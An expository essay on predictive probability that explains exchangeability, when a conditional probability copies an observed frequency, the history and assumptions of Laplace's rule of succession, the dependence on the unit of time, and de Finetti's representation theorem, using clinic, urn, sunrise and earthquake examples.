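# When the probability of the next event equals the observed frequency: exchangeable events and the rule of succession

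## What does it mean for a probability to copy an observed frequency?

In the simplest form of predictive inference, we count the successes and failures among past events and use the counts to estimate the probability that the next event of the same kind will be a success. Suppose a clinic has given a treatment to ten patients and seven have recovered. How probable is it that the eleventh will recover?

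If seven of ten patients have recovered, one natural probability for the next patient's recovery is 0.7, the share of recoveries so far. Another is 8/12, or about 0.667, which comes from the rule of succession of the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The rule adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of events before dividing. The two probabilities differ by about three percentage points. With 700 recoveries among 1,000 patients, they would differ by less than a twentieth of a point, which would rarely matter. But after ten recoveries in ten patients, copying the share makes the next recovery certain, while Laplace's rule gives it a probability of 11/12.

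The relative frequency of success is the share of observed events that were successes. With a successes in N events, it is a/N, which anyone with the records can check. The probability that the next event will be a success is harder to define, because people use "probability" to mean different things. Most work on this problem treats a probability as a person's degree of confidence, and the definitions below do the same.

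### Prices, conditions and rules

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti measured a person's degree of confidence by a betting price. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) presents his view, a person's probability for an event is the price at which they would either buy or sell a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A doctor whose probability for the eleventh recovery is 0.7 would either buy or sell, for 70 cents, a bet that pays a dollar if it happens.

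If the same doctor also puts 0.4 on the eleventh patient failing to recover, the doctor's prices are inconsistent, and a bookmaker can sell the doctor both tickets for $1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay a dollar, so the doctor loses ten cents whether or not the patient recovers. Probabilities are coherent when no set of bets at the holder's own prices guarantees the holder a loss. The betting argument has weaknesses (a person may have no single fair price, or may value a dollar differently when poor), and the encyclopedia discusses several of them. The relevant part here is the requirement that a person's opinions be consistent with one another, which they can be whether or not any of them fits the world.

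The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of A on the supposition that B happens. It is usually defined as the probability that both happen divided by the probability of B, provided the probability of B is above zero. In betting terms, it is the price of a bet on A that the parties call off, with the stake returned, if B does not happen. The doctor can therefore state a probability for the eleventh recovery given seven recoveries in the first ten before treating anyone. If seven then do recover, and the doctor learns nothing else relevant, the doctor should, under the standard Bayesian rule of updating, adopt that number as the new probability.

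A predictive rule gives the probability of the next event after every possible record. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, define it as the whole sequence of such predictions, one before any data and then one for each stage given what has happened up to it. Laplace's recipe is a predictive rule. The rule of always answering a/N, which philosophers call the straight rule, seems to be one too, though it gives no answer before the first event and gives problematic answers after unbroken runs.

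### When order carries no information

Both answers for the eleventh patient use only the number of recoveries and ignore their order, which is sometimes a mistake. If the first three patients failed to recover and the next seven all recovered, the clinic may have been learning how to give the treatment, and a sensible doctor would put the next patient's probability of recovery well above 0.7. Ignoring the order makes sense only for someone who judges that it is irrelevant to predicting the next recovery.

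Exchangeability makes that judgement precise. Events are exchangeable for a person if the probability the person gives to any pattern of successes and failures depends only on how many successes it contains. Zabell (1989) explains in *The Rule of Succession* that all arrangements with the same number of successes are therefore equally likely. Seven successes can fall among ten events in 120 ways, and a person who regards the ten events as exchangeable gives all 120 the same probability.

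Exchangeability is weaker than independence, and the difference is what makes learning possible. Two events are enough to see it. Let someone hold these probabilities:

| | Second succeeds | Second fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First succeeds | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| First fails | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The events are exchangeable because success-then-failure and failure-then-success have the same probability, 0.1. Before seeing anything, the person gives the second event a 0.5 probability of success. Once the first has succeeded, only the top row still applies, and the probability of a second success is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The first event is evidence about what kind of events these are, but it has no causal influence on the second.

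Given the other numbers in the table, coherence requires the 0.8. Suppose the person accepts those numbers but sets the probability of a second success, given a first, at 0.5. An opponent can then gain 0.15 whatever happens by making three trades at the person's own prices: buying the conditional bet for 0.50, selling the person a bet on two successes for 0.40, and buying half a unit of a bet on the first success for 0.25. If both events succeed, the opponent gains 0.50 on the conditional bet, loses 0.60 on the bet on two successes and gains 0.25 on the last bet. If the first succeeds and the second fails, the opponent's total is −0.50 + 0.40 + 0.25. If the first fails, the conditional bet is called off and the opponent keeps 0.40 − 0.25.

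Other exchangeable tables behave differently. For two tosses of a coin that the person is sure is fair, all four cells hold 0.25, and the probability for the second toss stays at 0.5 whatever the result of the first. For two draws without replacement from an urn holding one black and one white ball, the mixed cells hold 0.5 each and the others zero, so a first black ball makes a second impossible. This negative correlation depends on the urn running out of balls. *Binomial Prediction Using the Frequent Outcome Approach* (2022) uses O'Neill's result that exchangeable events cannot be negatively correlated in a sequence that could go on forever. In such a sequence, they are positively correlated whenever the person is unsure of the long-run proportion. Exchangeability by itself therefore allows learning but doesn't require it or determine how fast it should go.

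### Frequency mimicking

When events are exchangeable, the probability that the next one is a success can depend on the record only through the number of events seen, N, and the number of successes among them, a. The symbol p(a,N) denotes this probability, and q(a,N+1) denotes the probability, before any events are seen, of exactly a successes in N+1 events. In the two-event table, q(0,2) is 0.4, q(1,2) is 0.2 (the two mixed cells together) and q(2,2) is 0.4, while p(1,1) is 0.8 and p(0,1) is 0.2.

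This is close to the notation of Lad and Sanfilippo (2019), in *Predictive distributions that mimic frequencies over a restricted subdomain*, who also supply the central definition. A conditional probability mimics a frequency when

p(a,N) = a/N.

The doctor who answers 0.7 after seven recoveries in ten patients copies the observed frequency, at least for that count and that number of patients. The doctor who answers 8/12 does not, and neither does the person in the two-event example. After one success in one event, the observed frequency is 1, but that person's probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.8.

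The p's and q's are two descriptions of one opinion, and when all the q's are positive a standard formula leads from one to the other. It is simplest in terms of the odds on the next event, the probability of a success divided by the probability of a failure:

p(a,N) / (1 − p(a,N)) = [(a+1) / (N+1−a)] × [q(a+1,N+1) / q(a,N+1)].

In the clinic example, a = 7 and N = 10, so the disagreement depends on only two totals, eight recoveries among eleven patients and seven among eleven. The probability that the next patient recovers is 8/12 for someone who, before treating anybody, thought those totals equally likely, and 0.7 for someone who thought eight a sixth more likely than seven. Neither opinion looks unreasonable, and it would be odd to feel strongly about the difference. Any trouble comes from making the same choice for every count and every number of events at once.

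Lad and Sanfilippo point out that, for a single sample size N, any values p(0,N), p(1,N), …, p(N,N) strictly between 0 and 1 belong to some coherent exchangeable opinion about N+1 events. Coherence therefore allows a person to copy the frequency for some counts and depart from it for others, and Lad and Sanfilippo think that people do roughly this. In their example, a beekeeper is about to inspect 100 hives out of thousands for new queen cells. If between 25 and 60 hives have them, the beekeeper will use the observed frequency as the probability for the next hive, having no information good enough to justify adjusting it. If the count falls outside that range, the beekeeper would shift the probability back towards the range, and even a count of zero would leave it at 0.10 or more.

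Lad and Sanfilippo see the same habit on both sides of a long dispute in statistics. Frequentists officially use the sample frequency to estimate an unknown probability, but when the result looks strange they start to doubt the data and often want to repeat the experiment. Bayesians officially adjust the sample frequency in the light of prior information, but they often just adopt a figure they hear about something they had never thought about. Lad and Sanfilippo offer no survey to support this observation about practice, but it is easy to recognise.

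### Frequentism and calibration

Two other claims put the number 0.7 beside a record of seven successes in ten, and both are easy to confuse with frequency mimicking.

In its finite form, frequentism defines the probability of an attribute in a class of things as the proportion of the class that has it. The English logician John Venn wrote in 1876 that "probability is nothing but that proportion". On this view, the probability of recovery among the ten patients is 0.7 by definition, and the doctor has nothing left to judge. But the eleventh patient is not one of the ten. Adding that patient to the class changes the proportion to 7/11 or 8/11, depending on the outcome the doctor was trying to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further difficulties, including that a coin tossed only once would have a probability of heads of 0 or 1 whatever its shape, and that every coin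 tossed an odd number of times would be biased. Some frequentists instead define probability as the limit of the frequency in an infinite series of trials, but no finite record, however long, constrains that limit.

A probability can equal an observed frequency without being defined as one. When the beekeeper finds the event in 40 of 100 hives and gives a probability of 0.40 for the next hive, that number is a degree of confidence that happens to equal the frequency. The same beekeeper's answer of at least 0.10 after finding the event in none of 100 hives is also a probability. If probability were the observed frequency, that answer would be wrong, because the frequency is 0.

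Calibration describes a forecaster's record by comparing many forecasts with what happened afterward. In the standard example, given in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), it rains on 60% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain. Frequency mimicking instead compares a single conditional probability with the frequency of earlier events, so a person's opinions can have this property before any forecast has come true or false.

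Each can occur without the other. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is calibrated, whatever the recent weather. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gives this kind of forecaster as a reason why calibration is not enough to make forecasts good. In the other direction, imagine events that strictly alternate, success first, and a forecaster who always announces the frequency so far. After two events, after four, after six, the announcement is 50%, and a success follows every time. The copying is exact and the calibration is terrible. (Anyone who noticed the alternation would of course stop treating the events as exchangeable.)

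*The calibration question* (1984) argues that the limiting frequency is irrelevant to evaluating the probability of any particular event. It proposes treating calibration as a feature of a person's whole body of opinion, and under its definition every coherent body of opinion is well calibrated. If that definition is right, calibration cannot decide between 0.7 and 8/12 for the eleventh patient, since both belong to coherent bodies of opinion.

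Frequency mimicking looks almost identical to what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the Principle of Direct Probability. Under this principle, given that the relative frequency of some outcome in a suitable class is x, a rational person's probability for that outcome is x. This is hard to dispute for members of the class. If the doctor learns that seven of the ten patients recovered, but not which seven, the probability that the fourth patient is among them is 7/10. This follows from exchangeability alone, and the defender of 8/12 agrees. But the eleventh patient is outside the class the doctor has counted, and exchangeability alone does not require carrying the observed frequency over to that patient as a probability of 0.7.

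The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (2004), in *Updating on Statistics*, wrote that "statistical data are a prime determinant of subjective probabilities" and called this the truth in frequentism. The data need not be the only determinant. Laplace's rule also adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of events, which affects the probability a good deal after one patient and very little after a thousand.

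## Where does the rule of succession come from, and what does it assume?

The rule of succession gives the eleventh patient a probability of 8/12 because it assumes that, before treatment begins, every number of recoveries from zero to ten is equally likely among the first ten patients. The English minister Thomas Bayes set out this assumption in an essay that his friend Richard Price found among his papers after Bayes died in 1761. Price presented it to the Royal Society of London on 23 December 1763, and it appeared in print in 1764, according to *The True Title of Bayes’s Essay* (2013).

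### From Bayes's table to Laplace's rule

In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes imagined a level square table on which a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere. Someone throws a ball and draws a line through the point where it stops, parallel to one side of the table. The person then throws another ball N times and counts a success whenever it stops to the left of the line. The line's position fixes the probability of success on each throw. Bayes asked what someone who knows only the numbers of successes and failures can infer about that probability.

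Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, an entry in an online reference work, uses the same kind of set-up to derive the rule without calculus. With the clinic's numbers, seven of ten balls have stopped to the left of the line. The ten balls and the ball that fixed the line mark eleven points across the table, which make twelve gaps, including the one at each end. All left-to-right orderings of twelve randomly thrown balls are equally likely, so for someone who doesn't know the widths of the gaps, the next ball has a 1/12 chance of landing in each. The seven balls to the left of the line make eight gaps there, so the probability of another success is 8/12. With *a* successes in *N* throws, *a* + 1 of the *N* + 2 gaps are on the left, so the probability is (*a* + 1)/(*N* + 2).

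Laplace calculated the probability of the next event in 1774, apparently without knowing of Bayes's work, as Zabell recounts. Neither Bayes nor Price had calculated it. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace 1902), the English translation of his 1814 book, gives the general method. For each possible cause of what we have observed, we calculate the probability of that cause given the observations, multiply it by the probability of the future event if that cause is the real one, and add up the products. When events repeat, the causes are the possible values of θ, the long-run frequency of success. Laplace starts with a uniform prior, which treats every value of θ from 0 to 1 as equally probable.

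If we knew θ, any particular record with a successes in N events would have probability θ^a × (1−θ)^(N−a), whatever the order. Averaging over all values of θ gives the probability of that record for someone who doesn't know θ:

∫₀¹ θ^a (1−θ)^(N−a) dθ = a! (N−a)! / (N+1)!

Here a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a (and 0! is 1). The same record followed by one more success has a+1 successes in N+1 events, so its probability is (a+1)! (N−a)! / (N+2)!. Dividing the probability of the longer record by that of the shorter one leaves

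p(a,N) = (a+1)/(N+2).

In the clinic, any one pattern of seven recoveries among ten patients has probability 1/1320, and the same pattern followed by an eighth recovery has probability 1/1980. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next patient recovers, which is 2/3, or 8/12.

There are 120 patterns with seven recoveries, so the probability of seven recoveries is 120/1320, or 1/11. Every other count from zero to ten also has probability 1/11. In general, the uniform prior makes q(a,N) equal to 1/(N+1) for every a.

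Bayes used this property to justify the table. In an explanatory note, he argued that someone who knows nothing about an event beforehand has no reason to expect one number of successes in N trials rather than another, and that the same is true of the balls on the table. Price reports that Bayes had first meant to assume directly that all values of the unknown probability are equally likely, but came to think that this "might not perhaps be looked upon by all as reasonable". Bayes therefore kept the disputable step out of the proofs and argued for it separately.

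### Drawing from an urn without replacement

Long-run frequency is hard to apply to a finite collection, because an observer who tags each raven after noting its colour will eventually run out of ravens. The natural model is an urn of M balls, each black or white, drawn without replacement. Suppose every number of black balls from 0 to M is equally likely.

The Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier solved this problem in 1799. If a of the N balls drawn so far are black, the probability that the next ball is black is again (a+1)/(N+2), regardless of the urn's size. Several people rediscovered the result, including the English philosopher C. D. Broad, who in 1918 treated the case in which every ball so far has been black.

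We can check this with two small urns. If the urn holds two balls, the three possible compositions have probability 1/3 each. The first ball is black with probability 1/2 and both are black with probability 1/3, so after one black ball the next is black with probability 2/3. If the urn holds three balls, the four possible compositions have probability 1/4 each. The first ball is still black with probability 1/2 and the first two are both black with probability 1/3, so the probability that the second is black after a black first ball is again 2/3.

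The historian of mathematics Isaac Todhunter called this agreement with Laplace's result "remarkable" in 1865. Zabell explains it with exchangeability. If M events are exchangeable, all sequences with the same number of successes are equally probable, so the probabilities of the possible totals determine the probability of every sequence. Each total has probability 1/(M+1) in both cases, by assumption for the urn and by the calculation above for the uniform prior. The two therefore give the same probability to every sequence of the M events, and they also agree about the next ball. For instance, a success, a failure and two more successes, in that order, have probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20 in both cases.

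The opening section's odds formula, which de Finetti published in another form in 1937, also gives Laplace's rule if q(a+1,N+1) and q(a,N+1) are equal. The odds on a success are then (a+1) to (N+1−a).

The finite version matters because some critics, including the economist John Maynard Keynes, objected to the "unknown probabilities" in Laplace's derivation. With it, someone can adopt the rule without mentioning θ or an infinite series, just by judging that all the totals are equally likely.

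It matters that the drawn balls stay out of the urn. Laplace gives an example with two balls in which each ball is returned after it is drawn. After two white draws, either one ball is white or both are. Laplace treats these as equally probable beforehand, and two white draws are four times as probable if both balls are white, so the probabilities become 1/5 and 4/5. The third draw is then white with probability 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5, or 9/10, whereas the rule of succession would give 3/4. Replacement lets the draws go on forever, but with only two balls, the possible totals of white draws are not equally likely. As the number of balls grows, the answer approaches the rule's 3/4.

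### The sunrise

Laplace's most notorious application of the rule concerns the sun. Assuming that history goes back five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, and that the sun rose on every one of them, he put the odds that it would rise again tomorrow at 1,826,214 to one. In the next sentence, he added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can stop the sun from rising. Zabell complains, with some justice, that critics too often quote the figure without this qualification.

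The sunrise example was already in use in 1739, when David Hume wrote that it would seem ridiculous to call tomorrow's sunrise only probable. Price replied in an appendix to Bayes's essay, imagining a person newly arrived in the world who sees the sun set and has no idea whether it will come back. After the sun's first return, Price puts the odds at three to one that the chance of another return is greater than 1/2, which is different from the odds on another return.

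Under the uniform prior, after n successes in a row the probability that θ exceeds 1/2 is 1 − (1/2)^(n+1). That is 3/4 after one success, while Laplace's rule gives the next success a probability of 2/3. After ten successes, the odds are 2,047 to one that θ exceeds 1/2, but only 11 to one that the next event will be a success. The odds differ because an event can fail even when θ is well above 1/2. If θ is 0.9, for example, it fails one time in ten. The French naturalist Buffon overlooked this difference in 1777, when he borrowed Price's story and gave odds of 2 to the power 2,189,999 to one on tomorrow's sunrise. Laplace objected to the method.

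Price also worked out how little we can learn about θ from a short record. In his example, someone who has heard the results of eleven lottery draws, ten blanks and one prize, guesses that the true ratio of blanks to prizes lies between 9 to 1 and 11 to 1. The probability that this guess is right is only about 0.08. After 100 blanks and 10 prizes it is about 0.25, and after 10,000 and 1,000, with nearly the same limits, it is above 0.97. So the probability for the next draw can be close to the observed frequency even when the true proportion is very uncertain.

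Price warned that all such deductions "suppose a previous total ignorance of nature", but almost no one who has an opinion about sunrises starts from such ignorance. Zabell points out a more basic problem. Most people think it very improbable that the sun will rise tomorrow and fail to rise the day after, but they think it far more improbable that it will fail to rise tomorrow and rise the day after. The order matters to them, so they don't regard sunrises as exchangeable, and the rule doesn't apply.

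### The principle of indifference

The statistician R. A. Fisher observed that the rule follows mathematically from its assumptions, so it can give a bad result only in an example that violates them. Critics in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries doubted that the possible compositions of an urn should count as equally likely, and that nature resembles an urn.

The equal likelihoods come from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favour any of them. The logician George Boole (1854) and the German philosopher Johannes von Kries (1886) were among its most effective critics. Their main objection was that the same state of ignorance is compatible with more than one list of alternatives.

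An urn of ten balls, each black or white, has eleven possible compositions. Someone who considers these equally likely and draws nine black balls will give the tenth a probability of 10/11 of being black. But there are also 1,024 ways to colour the individual balls. Someone who considers those equally likely will say 1/2, because only two colourings fit the nine draws, one with a black tenth ball and one with a white. This person will say 1/2 whatever the earlier draws were, and so will never learn from them. Neither person has a reason to favour any of the possibilities they are considering.

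Laplace recognized the danger of assuming that cases are equally likely, at least in simple problems. The mathematician d'Alembert had calculated the probability of at least one head in two tosses as 2/3, by counting "heads at once", "tails then heads" and "tails twice" as three equally likely cases. Laplace corrected this to 3/4 and called the weighing of such cases "one of the most delicate points of the theory of chance".

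Defenders of the principle often replied that it applies only where we have no prior knowledge, and that the critics' examples break this condition. Keynes doubted that anyone is ever in that position. The economist and logician William Stanley Jevons had argued that the statement "a platythliptic coefficient is positive" has a probability of one half because we know nothing about it. Keynes replied that we know a good deal about the words "coefficient" and "positive", and asked whether every statement in Arabic has a probability of one half for people who know no Arabic.

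Von Kries fell back on a narrower principle, under which alternatives are equally probable when we know something about them and that knowledge is evenly balanced. Zabell thinks the best statements of this principle are close to tautologies, and concludes that alternatives are equally probable when we judge them to be so. That seems right, and it means that ignorance alone can't justify the rule. The doctor's 8/12 follows from an opinion about the eleven patients, which the doctor may or may not hold.

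*Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that a uniform prior makes θ as likely to lie between 0 and 0.0001 as between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes succeed only in rare edge cases. Arbital suggests that even in Laplace's time, the hypotheses that the sun always rises and that it never rises deserved extra weight, and that extra weight greatly affects the probability that a law holds.

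### Nature as an urn

Boole also noted that the rule assumes that observing an event is like drawing a ball. Jevons fully accepted this comparison and likened nature to an infinite ballot-box. Price had earlier reasoned about a die with an unknown number of sides and said the results applied strictly to natural events. The Marquis de Condorcet went further in 1785, writing that we expect the sun to rise for the same kind of reason that we expect not to draw the one black ball among ten million white ones on the first try.

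Prevost and L'Huilier, who had solved the urn problem, disagreed with Condorcet. They argued that a child or an animal expects natural events to repeat without having to calculate anything, so this expectation comes from instinct and can exist without a numerical probability. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand later added that the probability of drawing the black ball is the same for everyone, while the probability of sunrise varies from person to person. These are fair observations about where our expectations come from, but they don't show that a person can't put a number on an expectation. Zabell finds surprisingly little argument in much of this debate.

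Venn, who gave the rule of succession its name, raised a more damaging objection by producing cases in which past successes make future ones less likely. A simple example is drawing without replacement from an urn known to hold five black and five white balls, like the two-ball urn in the opening section. Each black ball drawn makes the next less likely to be black, whereas Laplace's rule raises the probability after every success. Repetition alone therefore doesn't justify the rule, and Venn and others concluded that it needs a further assumption about the events. In 1924 the English logician W. E. Johnson stated one precisely. His assumption, exchangeability, replaces the vague question of whether nature resembles an urn. Exchangeability still isn't sufficient, because draws from the five-and-five urn are exchangeable too. The rule fails for that urn because the possible totals of black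 balls are not equally likely, since ten draws always produce exactly five.

The mathematician Augustus De Morgan, Laplace's most enthusiastic advocate in England, wrote in an 1847 book that the rule covers only "pure induction", in which we know nothing except the observed instances (quoted in Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023, *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession*). He was replying to critics who thought the rule's probabilities too low. He called these probabilities "merely minima", which other knowledge may raise. For example, he thought someone who already believes that uniform laws govern nature may learn as much from one instance of something new as another person would from many.

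Treating the rule's probability as a minimum answers the complaint about the sunrise, but it only works when the run is unbroken and background knowledge favours regularity. Knowing what is in the urn can push the probability below that minimum. After seven recoveries in ten, the rule gives 8/12 to a recovery and 4/12 to a failure. These add up to one, so knowledge that raises one lowers the other, and they can't both be minima.

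### Counting in days or in hours

Even if we accept all this, we must still decide what counts as one event. Patients are already separate units, but we have to choose how to divide a stretch of time.

Suppose a new seismograph runs for a day without recording an earthquake, and we want the probability that the second day will be quiet too. If a day is one event, Laplace's rule gives 2/3, or about 0.667. If an hour is one event, we have seen 24 quiet hours and need another 24. The probability is then 25/26 × 26/27 × … × 48/49, which cancels to 25/49, or about 0.510. The same record gives different answers depending on whether we count days or hours.

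| Unit | Quiet units so far | Probability of a quiet first day, before any data | Probability of a quiet second day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 ≈ 0.667 |
| Hour | 24 | 1/25 | 25/49 ≈ 0.510 |
| Minute | 1,440 | 1/1,441 | 1,441/2,881 ≈ 0.500 |

The rule's answer depends on the unit of time chosen. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, give the example of two seismologists, one of whom treats a decade as a single trial and the other as ten one-year trials. They disagree before they have any data, because a uniform prior on the chance of an earthquake per decade differs from a uniform prior on the chance per year. The rule gives an event that has never happened a probability of one half in the first unit of time, whatever the unit. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* identifies this as the reason the rule tends to overestimate the chance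 of unprecedented events.

Some forecasters deal with the problem by using more knowledge. Tom Davidson, in work on when advanced AI might arrive, estimates the probability of success in the first year from comparable cases. Jonas Moss chooses a natural unit, uses the uniform prior for that unit, and converts the prior for other units.

Sevilla and Erdil instead look for a prior that doesn't depend on the unit. They assume that events arrive at random at an unknown constant rate r, and require the prior for r to keep the same form whether we measure time in hours or in years. Only a density proportional to 1/r meets the requirement. Its total is infinite, so it isn't a proper probability distribution, but after S events in a period T, with S at least one, it gives a proper answer. The probability of no event during a further time t is

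(1 + t/T)^(−S).

The formula uses only the ratio t/T, so the unit of time cancels. In their example, Chile had two earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in the twelve years after the one in 2010. The formula gives a probability of about 38% that none will occur in the next seven and a half years, while Laplace's rule, counting in months, gives 24%. With a record that starts in 1906 and includes thirteen later earthquakes, the formula gives 44% and Laplace's rule, counting in years, gives about 40%.

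Under this prior, which removes the dependence on the unit of time, the expected rate after the data is exactly S/T, the observed rate. This brings back the earlier problem with unbroken runs. If S is zero, the formula implies that the event will certainly never happen. Sevilla and Erdil therefore recommend adding one imaginary success, which changes the exponent to −(S+1) for a fixed observation period. For the seismograph, the probability of a quiet second day becomes 1/2 in any unit, the value that Laplace's rule approaches as the units shrink. They acknowledge that the extra success makes low rates artificially unlikely, and that the formula is a poor guide when there are good reasons to expect a long wait or when the forecast covers a much longer period than the record.

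## Why do exchangeable opinions move towards the observed frequency?

Laplace's rule requires judging that the events are exchangeable and that every total is equally likely. Many doctors who judge the clinic's patients exchangeable would not think every total equally likely. Some will expect most patients to recover, and others will expect the treatment to work on nearly everyone or on hardly anyone. But after 700 recoveries among 1,000 patients, most of these doctors will give the next patient a probability of recovery close to 0.7. De Finetti's representation theorem explains why, and shows which exchangeable opinions stay away from the observed frequency however long the record gets.

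### A finite opinion as a mixture of urns

The finite form of the theorem concerns a fixed number of events, N, that someone regards as exchangeable. It uses N+1 urns of N balls each, containing 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N black balls. One urn is chosen at random, with probability q(j,N) for the urn with j black balls, and all its balls are drawn one by one without replacement. If black counts as success, this procedure gives every sequence of successes and failures the same probability that the person does.

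Zabell's proof starts with the number of successes among the N events, j, to which the person gives probability q(j,N). Given that total, exchangeability makes all the orders equally likely, and so does drawing all N balls from an urn with j black ones. The procedure and the person therefore agree on the probability of each sequence. Conversely, any set of q's that adds up to one gives an exchangeable opinion, and different q's give different opinions.

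For the person in the opening section's two-event table, the urn with two black balls has probability 0.4, the urn with one ball of each colour has 0.2, and the urn with two white balls has 0.4. The mixed urn makes a success less likely after a success, but the two single-colour urns, where the second ball always matches the first, are together four times as probable. One success therefore raises this person's probability of another from 0.5 to 0.8.

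### The general rule of succession

We can also use the urns to find the probability of the next event. To predict event N+1, we imagine urns of N+1 balls and draw all but one. If a of the N drawn balls are black, the urn held either a+1 black balls, in which case the remaining ball is black, or only a, in which case it is white.

In an urn with a+1 black balls, the last ball is black with probability (a+1)/(N+1). In an urn with a black balls, the last ball is white with probability (N+1−a)/(N+1). Multiply each by the probability of its urn and drop the factor 1/(N+1), which both share. The case in which the last ball is black then has weight B = (a+1) × q(a+1,N+1), and the case in which it is white has weight W = (N+1−a) × q(a,N+1). The general rule is

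p(a,N) = B / (B + W).

This is the odds formula from the opening section, written as a probability. The denominator is (N+1) times q(a,N), so the formula works whenever the person gave the observed total a positive probability.

If the two urns are equally likely, their q's cancel, leaving Laplace's (a+1)/(N+2), as in the last section. This requires only that these two neighbouring totals be equally likely, so someone can agree with Laplace after one record and disagree after others.

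In the odds form, the factor (a+1)/(N+1−a) depends only on the record, and it is close to the observed odds, a/(N−a), when the counts of successes and failures are both large. The person's earlier opinion enters only through the ratio of q(a+1,N+1) to q(a,N+1). If the person thought a+1 successes in N+1 events about as likely as a successes, this ratio is near 1, and with large counts the prediction is close to the observed frequency.

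Suppose an optimistic doctor gives each total number of recoveries a probability proportional to that number plus one. Among eleven patients, eleven recoveries are then twelve times as probable as none, and eight are 9/8 times as probable as seven. After seven recoveries in ten, the odds on another are 8/4 × 9/8, so the probability is 9/13, or about 0.692, compared with Laplace's 0.667. After 700 in 1,000, the relevant totals are 701 and 700, which differ in probability by about one part in 700. The doctor's probability is then 0.6999 and Laplace's is 0.6996. The doctor is as optimistic as ever about the full range of totals, but gives neighbouring totals almost equal probabilities.

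Zabell observes that when the number of events is large, neighbouring totals are often about equally likely. Only a sharply peaked opinion would make 701 recoveries much more or less likely than 700.

### Getting the opinion back from the predictions

The general rule turns q's into p's. Lad and Sanfilippo point out that it can also be run backwards, which is much less widely known. Write r(i) for the odds p(i,N)/(1−p(i,N)), and C(N+1,a) for the number of ways to choose a events out of N+1. Then

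q(a,N+1) = q(0,N+1) × C(N+1,a) × r(0) × r(1) × … × r(a−1),

and q(0,N+1) takes whatever value makes the q's add up to one.

We can check the formula against the two-event table. The table's predictions after one event are p(0,1) = 0.2 and p(1,1) = 0.8, so the odds are 1/4 and 4. The formula then gives q(1,2) = 2 × 1/4 × q(0,2), which is half of q(0,2), and q(2,2) = 1/4 × 4 × q(0,2), which equals q(0,2). Since the three probabilities must add up to one, they are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, as in the table.

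For any predictions strictly between 0 and 1 at a single sample size, the formula gives an opinion that produces them, so they are coherent.

Predictions at different sample sizes do restrict one another. Take a record of a successes in N−1 events and consider the next two. Exchangeability requires a success followed by a failure to be as probable as a failure followed by a success:

p(a,N−1) × [1 − p(a+1,N)] = [1 − p(a,N−1)] × p(a,N).

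Rearranging this gives the identity that links sample sizes, which is simplest in terms of the odds on the next success:

odds after a successes in N−1 events = p(a,N) / [1 − p(a+1,N)].

With Laplace's rule, for instance, p(7,10) is 8/12 and p(8,10) is 9/12. After seven successes in nine events, the odds are therefore 8/12 to 3/12, or 8 to 3. This makes the probability 8/11, the same value the rule gives directly.

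Predictions that each look sensible can together violate the identity. Suppose someone gives success a probability of 0.5 at first, 0.8 after a success and 0.3 after a failure. The identity requires the odds at the start to be 0.3 to 0.2, which makes the first probability 0.6. With 0.5, success followed by failure has probability 0.10, while failure followed by success has probability 0.15, so this person does not regard the two events as exchangeable.

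*Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* gives a general theorem of this kind for infinite sequences. A predictive rule comes from an exchangeable opinion exactly when, at every stage, its predictions don't depend on the order of past events and swapping the outcomes of the next two events doesn't change their joint probability. For events that either succeed or fail, the second condition is the identity above.

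The identity also means that the predictions for a large sample determine the predictions for every smaller one. Someone who has assigned a probability to each possible record of 1,000 patients has therefore determined what to predict after seeing ten.

### Sequences that can go on

Nobody knows how many patients the clinic will eventually treat, so it matters whether an exchangeable sequence is extendible, meaning that it can be the start of a longer exchangeable one. Two draws without replacement from an urn holding one black and one white ball are exchangeable but not extendible. The two draws always differ, so if a third event were exchangeable with them, every pair among the three would have to differ. This is impossible because, with only two colours, at least two of the three must match.

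The infinite form of de Finetti's theorem applies to sequences that we can extend without end. For each such sequence there is exactly one prior, μ, on the values of θ from 0 to 1 such that, for every N and a,

q(a,N) = ∫₀¹ C(N,a) θ^a (1−θ)^(N−a) dμ(θ).

The expression inside the integral is the probability of exactly *a* heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability θ. Someone with an exchangeable opinion about an endless sequence therefore assigns the same probabilities as if a coin's unknown bias were drawn from μ and the coin were then tossed forever. The theorem also shows that the frequency of successes approaches a limit with probability one, and that μ is the person's distribution for that limit.

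Laplace started with θ and a prior for it, whereas de Finetti derived both from a judgement about the order of observable events. The theorem describes that opinion, not how the world produces the events. As *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* explains, when we sample from an urn of unknown composition, the composition is fixed, not picked at random, and the prior expresses what we think about it.

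The two-ball urn shows why the theorem needs an endless sequence. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) use this counterexample, from the statistician Persi Diaconis, in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*. Two black draws are impossible, so the average of θ² under the prior would have to be zero, which means θ would have to be 0 for certain. Two white draws are also impossible, so θ would have to be 1 for certain, and no prior can satisfy both conditions.

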